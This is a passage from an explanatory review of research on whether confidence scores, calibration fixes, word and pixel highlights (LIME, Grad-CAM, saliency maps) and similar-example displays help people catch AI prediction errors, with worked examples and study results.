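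Other systems use entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over the categories. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2023) describes both kinds of score and adds explanations of the score itself. For example, a model predicted with 57.8% confidence that a service worker earned under $50,000, and the explanation showed that its confidence would have been 30.1% if the worker had been a manager. These explanations improved people's understanding of the model and their trust in it, but neither measure shows whether people would reject more incorrect predictions.

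Language models write text in small pieces called tokens and compute a probability for each possible next token. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) took confidence scores from these probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D. For short trivia answers, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true".

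One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, such as "80%". This works without access to the token probabilities, but Steyvers and colleagues cite earlier research that found it less accurate. Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten answers agree, the score is 80%. This score measures how stable the answer is, so a model that makes the same mistake all ten times scores 100%.

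### Measuring and repairing calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Of all the verdicts with a score of 80%, for example, 80% should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts *N* verdicts into *M* bins by confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts:

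ECE = Σ_m (|*B_m*| / *N*) · |conf(*B_m*) − acc(*B_m*)|

Here |*B_m*| is the number of verdicts in bin *m*, conf(*B_m*) is their average confidence and acc(*B_m*) is the share that are correct. Suppose a model gives 900 verdicts a score of 95%, but 90% of them are correct, and gives another 100 a score of 60%, and 60% of those are correct. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.045, so the scores are off by 4.5 percentage points on average. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same ECE.

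Developers can often repair poor calibration without retraining the model. In temperature scaling, they divide every raw score by the same number *T* before applying softmax, and choose the *T* that best fits a set of examples with known answers. In the two-category example above, *T* = 2 lowers the confidence from 95% to 82%. A simpler method is to look up how often the model was right at each confidence level and show that figure instead. If 75% of the verdicts with confidence scores around 90% were correct, the interface shows 75%. Either correction can fail if the cases the model sees in use differ from the examples.

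Temperature scaling makes confidence scores more accurate but never changes which category the model picks. With two categories, it also doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence, so a reviewer who starts with the least confident verdicts finds the same errors as before.

### Why calibrated scores miss errors

In another invented example, a model makes 1,000 predictions with perfectly calibrated scores. It scores 900 of them at 95%, and 45 of these are wrong. It scores the other 100 at 60%, and 40 of these are wrong. A reviewer who checks only the low-confidence group and catches every error there corrects 40 of the 85 errors and leaves 45 in place.

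The score is still useful. By reading the low-confidence tenth of the predictions, the reviewer finds nearly half of the errors, whereas a random tenth would contain only eight or nine errors. But most of the errors are in the high-confidence group, because that group is nine times as large. To find them, the reviewer would have to read 900 predictions, of which only one in 20 is wrong.

Calibration is different from discrimination, which here means how well the score separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.6. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

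A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC, or AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties usually counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The table compares three ways of scoring the same 1,000 predictions.

| Scores | ECE | AUC | Errors found by checking the 100 lowest scores |
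|---|---|---|---|
| 91.5% for every prediction | 0 | 0.50 | 8 or 9 of 85 |
| 95% for 900 predictions, 60% for 100 | 0 | 0.70 | 40 of 85 |
| 52% for correct predictions, 51% for wrong ones | 0.40 | 1.00 | 85 of 85 |

The scores in the last row are badly calibrated but would be the most useful for finding errors. To use them, a real reviewer would have to notice that a one-point difference mattered.

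Language models are closer to the middle row. Yona and colleagues report that AUC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85 across methods and models. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still withhold about 28% of them. This share falls below 5% only at an AUC of 0.95 or more, which they say no current method reaches on such questions. At an AUC of 0.71, a reviewer who checked the doubtful answers instead of discarding them would have to check roughly 60 of every 100 answers.

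### Better-placed trust, same accuracy

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether people use confidence scores sensibly. Its 72 participants predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. When the interface showed the model's confidence, participants switched to its prediction more often if the score was above 80%, so they trusted the model more when it was more likely to be right. But participants and model together were no more accurate with the scores than without them.

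The paper suggests that people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same cases. A low score signals that people should rely on their own judgment, but this only helps if their judgment is better than the model's on those cases. In the invented example, suppose the reviewer ignores the model's 100 low-confidence predictions and decides those cases alone. Total errors fall from 85 to 65 if the reviewer gets 80 of them right, stay at 85 with 60 right, and rise to 95 with 50 right. The reviewer's trust follows the score equally well in all three scenarios.

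This may also explain why Bansal and colleagues found complementary performance with confidence scores on beer reviews, where people and the model were about equally accurate. Equal accuracy can make it easier for people to know what the model misses, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy also tested explanations, but that experiment added only nine participants, too few to support firm conclusions.

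In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2023) asked 135 Mechanical Turk workers to sort 192 distorted photos into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "bicycle". Each participant worked with one of three classifiers, which differed in accuracy. Participants chose a category alone, saw the classifier's advice, gave a final answer and then learned the correct one. Some saw only the classifier's top choice, while others saw a grid of categories in which a darker green meant higher confidence.

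| Classifier | Odds of a correct final answer when confidence was shown | Odds of changing the first answer when confidence was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than people | 23% lower | 56% higher |
| About as accurate as people | no clear difference | 41% higher |
| More accurate than people | 14% higher | 30% lower |

These effects on accuracy are small. Someone who would otherwise be right 70% of the time would be right about 64% of the time with the worst classifier and 73% with the best. Still, the effects suggest that showing confidence can do harm, because people with the worst classifier changed their answers more often and were right less often.

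The worst classifier was also the worst calibrated, so the experiment can't show whether low accuracy or bad calibration caused the harm. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect calibration and recommend varying the two separately. The grid also showed the model's second and third choices, so the two groups differed in more than whether they saw confidence. A person with a hard photo and a bad model may have picked one of these choices without otherwise having considered it.

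### Loans and job applicants

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) examined confidence together with explanations by reanalysing two of their own experiments, in which 146 people judged loan applications and 96 screened job applicants. Every participant saw the model's prediction, its confidence and an explanation. Some got a local explanation, which showed how much each field of the application (income, education and so on) had influenced the prediction. Others got a model-centric one, which gave rules or a summary of how the model generally behaves.

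When the prediction was correct, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that the participant was correct too (an odds ratio of 2.83). Local explanations raised those odds by 46%. The published coefficients imply the following rates:

| Correct predictions | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model-centric explanation | 49% | 73% |
| Local explanation | 59% | 81% |

Cau and Spano call this an improvement in accuracy, but because both tasks have only two possible answers, the table shows only how often people accepted correct verdicts (*a1*). To tell whether people had simply become more willing to accept predictions, readers would need to know how often they accepted wrong high-confidence predictions. The loan task included such predictions, but the paper doesn't report how often people accepted them.

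The paper analyses 133 decisions in which the model was wrong and had low confidence. Local explanations made people with a low need for cognition less likely to copy the error, and people with a high need for cognition more likely to copy it. The difference between the groups is barely statistically significant (p = 0.041). The copying rates reported in the text are also between 11% and 28%, while the coefficients imply 62% to 81% for the hiring task. Until someone replicates the result, it is weak support for Cau and Spano's suggestion to tailor explanations to personality.

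People could also easily have misread the confidence scores in the loan task, which were calculated from entropy and rescaled to run from 0 to 100. Scores below 44.3 counted as low. If the scale is 100 × (1 − entropy in bits), a score of 44.3 corresponds to a probability of about 87%. A participant who read it as a 44% chance of being right would have been far too suspicious of the prediction.

### Scores that are too high or too low

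People mostly fail to notice when confidence scores are wrong. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 Prolific workers whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The simulated AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants did ten practice tasks without feedback and then 30 more. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that its confidence was too high, and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that its confidence was too low. Most thought the scores were about right.

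During practice in a second experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on every answer. About three quarters of those shown miscalibrated scores now recognised the problem.

| Average confidence (AI right 70% of the time) | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy over first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
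| 60%, no help | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, no help | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, no help | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, with help | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, with help | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, with help | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

Misuse means switching to wrong advice, and disuse means failing to switch to correct advice. The paper defines both as percentages of tasks, but misuse reached 41% even though the AI was wrong in only 30% of the 30 tasks. The percentages must therefore refer to a smaller set of tasks, so they are safer to use for comparing groups than as absolute rates.

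When people weren't told that the AI's confidence scores were inaccurate, overconfident scores led them to accept more wrong advice, and underconfident scores led them to reject more correct advice. In both cases, people gained much less from the AI. Telling people that the scores were overconfident led them to accept less wrong advice but reject more correct advice, and their accuracy barely changed. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its scores, although the answers were as good as before.

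Ideally, participants would have subtracted ten points from the overconfident scores, but nobody told them how large the error was. The example in the instructions described an AI that claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, which is twice the actual gap and may have made them too suspicious. Li and colleagues conclude that the real solution is to calibrate the scores. Their results support this because people with calibrated scores gained the most in both experiments.

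### What language models convey

People who use a language model usually see no confidence score and have to judge its confidence from the way it writes. Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people do this. They showed 301 Prolific workers questions with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, usually with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. They then compared these estimates with confidence scores from the models' token probabilities, which the workers never saw.

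| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of people's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People shown the models' ordinary explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones. If the bell-curve model of signal detection theory holds, *d′* was 0.3 to 0.4 for people and about 1 for the models. The models' token probabilities contained a good deal of information that was missing from their explanations.

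People also overestimated the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, so someone who judged a model by its usual performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why people were so poor at telling which answers were wrong.

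In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's estimates closely followed these words and also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell correct answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]".

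Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They analyzed only the trials in which it happened to match, so no participant used such a system. In these trials, people's estimates were better calibrated and distinguished better between right and wrong answers, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across these experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. As in the income task, people could tell which answers were doubtful but could not find better ones.

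Wording can improve decisions, however. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and gave more correct answers. An exploratory analysis suggests they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal wording ("It's not clear, but...") had weaker effects that could be due to chance.

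Yona and colleagues want language models to express doubt when they are likely to give a different answer if asked again. They call this faithful uncertainty and argue that it is easier to achieve than a reliable warning of error, because it depends only on the model's internal state, not on the facts. A reviewer would then know which answers are unstable. But a model that consistently gives the same wrong answer would state it confidently, so the reviewer would get no warning. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think only better knowledge can remove them.

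### When a score replaces the check

Even calibrated scores can lead a reviewer to catch fewer errors. On the cost-benefit account, a check that always reveals the right answer is worthwhile when (1 − *p*) · *B* exceeds the effort it takes, where *B* is again the value of a right answer to the reviewer and *p* is the model's overall accuracy if no scores are shown, or the verdict's own score if calibrated scores are shown.

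For the 1,000 predictions above, checking a prediction is worth 0.085 *B* on average if the reviewer has no confidence scores. With scores, a check is worth 0.40 *B* for a low-confidence prediction and 0.05 *B* for a high-confidence one.

| Cost of one check | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 *B* | checks nothing, catches 0 errors | checks 100, catches 40 errors |
| 0.06 *B* | checks all 1,000, catches 85 errors | checks 100, catches 40 errors |

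A confidence score helps when checking takes a lot of effort, because a reviewer who would have accepted everything now checks the doubtful predictions. But if checking takes little effort, the score gives a careful reviewer a good reason to stop reading 900 predictions, and they miss 45 errors they would have caught. The reviewer still gains, as in the first case, because the time saved is worth more to them than the errors. The organisation loses if it cares more about those errors than the reviewer does.

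Real reviewers probably check less thoroughly than this, and most crowdworkers in these experiments seem closer to the first row than the second. A score can help them reject errors if wrong verdicts have lower scores and the reviewers can do better than the model on the doubtful ones. An organisation that directs its reviewers to low-confidence verdicts could also have them check a random sample of the confident ones. In the invented example, a sample of 100 would contain about five errors, enough to show that the high-confidence group isn't safe to ignore.

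## Highlighted words, pixels and features

Feature attributions highlight the words, pixels or table fields that most influenced a model's prediction. In most experiments, people who see these highlights are no more accurate than people who see the prediction without them, even though highlights should be more help in checking a prediction than a confidence score, which can only show that it is doubtful. One reason is that the usual methods highlight whatever supported the prediction, and most inputs contain something that supports a wrong one.

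### How LIME scores words

Many of the highlights in these experiments come from LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It works with any classifier because it only needs to observe how the output changes when the input changes. LIME explains a prediction about a text in five steps:

1. It makes many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words removed.
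2. It runs the model on every copy and records the probability of the class it is explaining.
3. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
4. It fits a linear formula that estimates the recorded probability from the words still present. The formula may use only a few words, say ten.
5. It returns the words with the largest coefficients, and the interface highlights them.

In symbols, LIME looks for the formula *g* that minimises

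Σ π(*z*) · (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z′*))² + Ω(*g*)

Here *f*(*z*) is the model's probability for the copy *z*, and *z′* is a list of ones and zeros that records which words the copy still contains. The weight is π(*z*) = exp(−*D*²/σ²), where *D* is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance. Ω(*g*) penalises complicated formulas. For text, it is zero if *g* stays within the permitted number of words and infinite otherwise. For images, LIME greys out patches of similar pixels instead of removing words.

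The formula approximates the model only near one input. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the model is highly non-linear even that close to the input. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that fitting the formula also introduces uncertainty, but a highlighted word looks the same to the reviewer whether or not its coefficient is reliable.

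### How Grad-CAM scores parts of an image

For image models, a common alternative is Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping, from *Grad-CAM* (2016). It applies to convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns. The last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse maps, each of which records where in the image a certain pattern appears. Grad-CAM works out how much each map matters for a class and adds the maps up accordingly:

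*α_k* = (1/*Z*) Σ_ij ∂*y* / ∂*A_k*(*i*, *j*)

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k *α_k* · *A_k*)

In these formulas, *y* is the model's raw score for the class, *A_k*(*i*, *j*) is the value of map *k* at one position, and *Z* is the number of positions. The gradient ∂*y*/∂*A_k*(*i*, *j*) measures how much the score would rise if that value rose slightly. The weight of map *k*, *α_k*, is the average of these gradients over all positions in the map. The interface then stretches the weighted sum over the image as a heatmap.

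Unlike LIME, Grad-CAM needs access to the model's internals, but it doesn't have to run the model on thousands of altered copies of the image. It can also produce a heatmap for any class. For a photo of a dog and a cat, the heatmap for "dog" should mark the dog, and the heatmap for "cat" should mark the cat. The max(0, …) in the formula removes negative values, so the reviewer sees only the regions that raised the score for the chosen class.

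### Why wrong verdicts come with evidence

An invented beer review reads, "Beautiful colour and a lovely smell, but it tastes flat." The drinker gave the beer a low rating, so the correct label is "negative". Suppose a simple model responds to only three of the words. LIME would remove words from the review in different combinations and record the model's output each time.

| Words left in | Probability of "positive" |
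|---|---|
| beautiful, lovely, flat | 67% |
| beautiful, lovely | 90% |
| beautiful, flat | 43% |
| lovely, flat | 38% |
| beautiful | 77% |
| lovely | 73% |
| flat | 18% |
| none of the three | 50% |

If all eight versions count equally, the best linear formula has coefficients of +0.24 for "beautiful", +0.20 for "lovely" and −0.31 for "flat". The model wrongly predicts "positive" with 67% confidence, and the interface highlights "beautiful" and "lovely". The coefficients for "negative" are the same with their signs reversed, so the interface would have highlighted "flat" if the model had predicted "negative". In both cases, the reviewer sees words that support the prediction. But when "beautiful" and "lovely" are highlighted, the reviewer doesn't see that "flat" affected the prediction more than either of them.

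Almost any text will contain at least one word that supports the model's verdict. The formula adds the coefficients of the words present to a starting value, so if the words together moved the result towards the verdict, at least one of them must have a positive coefficient. The highlights can also be entirely faithful to the model when its prediction is wrong, because a word like "beautiful" can raise the probability of "positive" even in a negative review.

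Highlights are more revealing when a model relies on something irrelevant. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. A person who saw this would stop trusting the classifier, even when it was right. But when a model has learned sensible cues, its mistakes are often on inputs like the beer review, where those cues point to the wrong answer. A strange highlight also doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong. A sentiment model may correctly learn that "problems" is a sign of praise because satisfied customers write "no problems".

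### Beer reviews, book reviews and logic questions

Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations help people beyond what a calibrated confidence score provides. One group saw the model's prediction and the score, and other groups also saw an explanation. Each group had about 100 people, and everyone doing the same task judged the same items.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law school questions |
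|---|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Model's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People's accuracy alone, in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| Form of explanation | highlighted text | highlighted text | written arguments |
| People who reported mostly ignoring the AI | 23% | 30% | 11% |

For the law school questions, participants saw an argument of at most two sentences instead of the highlights used for the reviews, because highlights can't easily show that one statement contradicts another. One of the researchers condensed the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote the arguments for wrong answers to match the book's tone and brevity. An incorrect AI answer could therefore come with an argument written to sound as good as the one for the correct answer.

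Unlike in the review tasks, people could earn a bonus by copying the model. Bonuses started at 30%, 50% and 85% accuracy, and someone who copied every answer would reach the first two thresholds. They would also earn 30 cents for each of the model's 13 correct answers. This task was therefore a weaker test of whether people would check the model when copying it earned no bonus.

In all three tasks, people with the verdict and confidence score achieved complementary performance, and explanations brought no significant further gain.

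On beer reviews and law school questions, an explanation of the predicted answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the averages don't show. On book reviews, however, people who saw highlights did about 5% better on the model's mistakes than people who saw only the score.

Bansal and colleagues suggest this is because most people could label those book reviews correctly on their own. Participants learned the right answer after every review, so they would have noticed the model's obvious mistakes and started to rely on it less. One participant reported ignoring the model's advice after it had led to two wrong answers. This explanation is plausible but inconsistent with the paper's discussion section, where Bansal and colleagues write that the model's errors overlapped with people's errors more on book reviews than in the other tasks.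 That would make the model's errors harder to notice.

The difference between beer and books may also just reflect which reviews the researchers happened to pick. The model made only eight errors in each set of reviews, and every participant saw the same eight. With 100 people per group, the averages for those reviews are fairly precise, but they can't show how people would respond to other errors.

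The survey answers suggest that few people used the explanations to look for mistakes. Of 409 participants whose answers the researchers analysed, 138 mentioned using the explanation. Only 17 described using it to check the model's reasoning, while 29 used it to read faster. Someone who skims the beer review above may miss the word "flat".

### Showing the case for the other answer

One possible fix is to highlight "flat" as well, in a different colour. Bansal and colleagues tested highlights for both labels in a pilot with 150 people and a simpler model. When the model was wrong, these highlights misled people less than highlights for the predicted label alone. But they also helped less when the model was right, so overall accuracy was no better.

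The researchers then tried to get both benefits with what they call adaptive explanations. The interface highlighted only the evidence for the predicted label when the model's confidence was above the median of about 89%, and the evidence for both labels when it was below. This gave 25 reviews of each kind in each review task. Seven of the model's eight errors were in the low-confidence half, where people would see the evidence for both labels.

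Adaptive explanations made people agree less often with the model's low-confidence predictions, but these people were no more accurate than those who saw only the confidence score. This was true even when one of the researchers picked the highlighted phrases by hand, so the quality of the automatic highlights can't fully explain the lack of improvement.

The way the reviews were split by confidence may explain why. If seven of the eight errors had below-median confidence, people could already tell from the score which reviews to check, and the highlights added little. Of the 25 low-confidence verdicts, 18 were correct, so doubting them more would help only if people could tell which seven to reject. The remaining error had high confidence, and for that review the adaptive display showed only the evidence for the wrong label.

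On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw adaptive explanations with hand-picked phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the score. On book reviews, the figures were 65% and 49%. A developer who relied on these ratings would conclude that the highlights worked.

### Highlights that carry no information

If people use highlights to judge whether a model is reliable, they should become suspicious when the highlights make no sense. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) tested this with 1,058 Mechanical Turk workers who guessed people's ages from photos. Most workers saw a model's prediction, and some also saw a saliency map, which marks the pixels that influenced a prediction. The maps came from integrated gradients, a method that adds up how strongly the prediction responds to each pixel as the image fades in from a blank one.

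All the predictions came from the same good model, but some of the maps did not. One group saw maps from a second model, which the researchers had trained on photos with darker backgrounds for young people and brighter backgrounds for old people. These maps often marked the wall behind the person as well as the face. Another group saw random blobs near the edge of the photo.

| What participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the explanations (out of 7) |
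|---|---|---|
| Photo only | 10.0 | – |
| Predicted age | 8.4 | – |
| Predicted age and genuine map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Predicted age and map from the flawed model | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Predicted age and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Predicted age from an AI called Pat, with a picture of Pat | 8.0 | – |

The predictions made people more accurate, but the maps had no significant effect on accuracy or on trust, which the researchers measured as the distance between a participant's guess and the model's. Participants rated random blobs only slightly less reasonable than genuine maps. They were as accurate when the AI was given a name and a face, which reveal nothing about how it works, as when they were shown the genuine maps.

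The results are too uncertain to rule out an effect from bad maps. Random maps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.48 years further from the model's, and genuine maps could have moved them up to 1.08 years closer. Chu and colleagues estimate that effects of this size are 30% to 40% of the usual distance.

Some participants noticed that the maps were wrong. One wrote that the AI was bad at recognising faces but that its ages sounded mostly correct, so they went along with it. This was reasonable, since the ages came from a good model and the participant could judge them from the photo. But it means this person judged the ages without the map, so even a genuine map would have done little to help them find an error.

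Meaningless explanations can also make a useless method look good. The papers that introduced LIME and Grad-CAM both report that explanations helped untrained people pick the better of two models. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran a similar test with a placebo. They showed 796 Mechanical Turk workers pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings in New York, one trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings. Participants saw bar charts of the features that mattered most for each model, or random bars if they were in the placebo group, and picked the model they thought would be more accurate in practice.

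| Source of the bars | Correct choices, basic data | Correct choices, data with more features |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.5% | 60.2% |
| Ridge regression | 55.1% | 46.7% |
| Lasso regression | 54.1% | 54.3% |
| SHAP | 52.6% | 69.5% |

Ridge and lasso are simple regression models whose coefficients serve as the explanation. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by averaging each feature's effect over the orders in which the features could be added. With the larger set of features, people in the placebo group, who saw random bars, chose the right model 60% of the time. Dinu and colleagues suspect that they relied on the prediction error also shown on the screen, because the model with the lower error was the right choice in six of the ten pairs. Without the placebo group, a researcher could have credited that 60% to the explanations.

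SHAP outperformed the placebo on these data, so people can get useful information from feature attributions. But the participants were choosing between two models, and knowing which model is better overall isn't enough for a reviewer to identify which of its predictions are wrong.

### What people miss when they follow the highlights

Highlights can also change which mistakes people make. In *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) asked 480 Mechanical Turk workers to read comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each of 48 comments, the workers estimated whether under a quarter, up to half, up to three quarters, or more of people would call it toxic. The correct answers came from 108 other workers who had judged whether the comments were toxic.

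The researchers deliberately chose many comments that the model got wrong. It picked the right quarter 37.5% of the time, while people without its help did so 54.4% of the time, so agreeing with the model more often would make people less accurate. The highlights came from a neural network that first selects the words it classifies as toxic and then predicts from those words only. If the network classified a comment as harmless, it highlighted little or nothing.

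| | Accuracy | Agreement with the model | Toxic comments missed | Harmless comments called toxic | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights only | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
| Prediction only | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Seeing the prediction made people agree with the model more often, and adding highlights didn't change this. Highlights without a prediction made people miss more toxic comments and wrongly label fewer harmless ones as toxic. People shown only highlights could tell toxic comments from harmless ones about as well as people with no AI, but they were less willing to call a comment toxic. In signal detection terms, with "toxic" as the signal, discrimination (*d′*) calculated from the group averages is about 1.5 in all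 four groups, while the cut-off (*c*) rises from about 0.2 with no AI to about 0.4 with highlights only.

Carton and colleagues think people focused on the highlighted text and overlooked toxic passages the model had failed to mark. However, the shift was significant only when participants saw no prediction. When they saw one, highlights moved both error rates in the same direction, but by amounts that could easily be due to chance.

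For content moderation, this could matter more than average accuracy. A moderator can look at a highlighted phrase and decide that it is harmless, but if the model misses an insult, no highlight draws attention to it. Highlights are therefore better suited to catching false alarms than omissions. Participants who saw a prediction also took about two seconds less per comment if they saw highlights with it. Highlighting words from a list of toxic terms, without regard to context, led to about the same accuracy and speed as the neural network.

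### When highlights help

In *Harnessing Explanations to Bridge AI and Humans*, Lai, Carton and Tan (2020) knew of no experiment in which highlighting words, pixels or features had significantly improved people's accuracy, except by making them trust a model that was more accurate than they were. They suggest that the effect of explanations depends on whether the model imitates a human skill or finds patterns that people don't know about. Most people know that "flat" is a criticism in a beer review, but few know which details of a criminal record predict another offence, so they can't judge whether a highlighted detail supports the prediction.

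In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2021) asked some of their 300 Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and others to predict whether a person had a high income. The explanations were rules that listed a few facts about the person, chosen so that the model would make the same prediction whatever the other facts were. Like a highlight, such a rule shows which facts were enough to produce the model's prediction, and it can hold just as well when that prediction is wrong.

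People predicting reoffending without help were right 63.7% of the time, and neither the model's predictions nor the rules made a significant difference. For income, the model's predictions improved accuracy, but adding the rules did not significantly improve it further. Participants followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones, but the rules didn't make them noticeably better at this. Only 14 of the 200 people with AI help were more accurate than their model, and four of those 14 had seen explanations.

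Even in a familiar task, some cases are ambiguous. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) tested whether highlights work better on clear cases. In the experiment, 200 Prolific workers read short biographies and decided whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. Everyone saw a model's prediction, and about half also saw LIME highlights. The experiment focused on 14 biographies that the model got wrong. For each of these, the most common answer among 12 volunteers in a preliminary test had differed from the model's, so workers who agreed with the model were less likely to have simply made the same mistake on their own.

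The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when they had no AI:

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) / 0.8

Here *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer. With five options, *a* is at least 0.2, so *d* runs from 0 if everyone agrees to 1 if the answers are evenly split. A biography counted as easy if *d* was below 0.25, meaning over 80% of people gave the same answer, and as hard if *d* was above 0.5, meaning fewer than 60% did.

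On easy biographies, people with highlights accepted fewer wrong verdicts than people without them. The advantage shrank as the biographies got harder, and on the hardest ones it became a small disadvantage. The overall trend was statistically significant (p = 0.039), but the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Within each difficulty level (easy, medium and hard), the two groups did not differ significantly in how much the wrong verdicts swayed them. The corresponding trend in accuracy was also not significant (p = 0.118). Even on easy biographies, people with highlights chose the model's wrong answer more often than people who had no AI.

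In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, by contrast, a highlighted path helped only in the hardest mazes. But the mazes and the biographies were hard in different ways. A large maze takes a lot of effort to solve, but anyone can see whether a path crosses a wall. A hard biography is short and easy to read, but it could describe either a physician or a surgeon, and highlighting the word "patients" doesn't settle which. Together, the results suggest that a highlight helps most when the answer takes a lot of work to find but is clear once someone points to the evidence.

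Highlights should suit questions about a text, because the answer is often in a single sentence. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, tested highlights for a language model's answers to such questions. They first had 40 people create explanations by marking the relevant words or writing out reasons. They then showed 136 other people the model's answers, half of which were wrong, with these explanations, machine-made highlights, reasons from ChatGPT or no explanation.

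Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine-made ones, but they didn't perform significantly better with them. Pafla and colleagues report that people who saw no explanations did better than those who saw human highlights, ChatGPT's reasons or one of the two kinds of machine highlights. The other kind, from integrated gradients, got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality and trust, yet the people who saw it scored highest of any group. People who trusted the AI less tended to do better, partly because the study was designed so that half of the AI's answers were wrong.

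These results count against the idea that highlights work whenever they let people verify an answer, because here the evidence was in the text and people had marked it by hand. One possible reason is that the passages were short enough for people to find the answers easily without help, as Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected in their Wikipedia experiments. If so, highlights should be more useful in long documents, where a reviewer can't read everything. But that is also where they are most likely to keep the reviewer from reading the sentence that shows the model is wrong.

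## Similar training examples

An example attribution shows the reviewer cases from the training data instead of marking parts of the input. Someone who has never heard of a lorikeet can compare the bird in a photo with three known lorikeets. Whether this helps depends largely on which examples the interface shows. When the model is wrong, examples from the predicted class expose the error if that class looks different from the true one, but make the error more convincing if the two look alike.

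### Nearest neighbours and influence functions

The simpler way to pick examples is by similarity. Before a neural network chooses a class for an image, it turns the image into a long list of numbers, called features. Two images count as similar if their features are close together, usually in straight-line distance:

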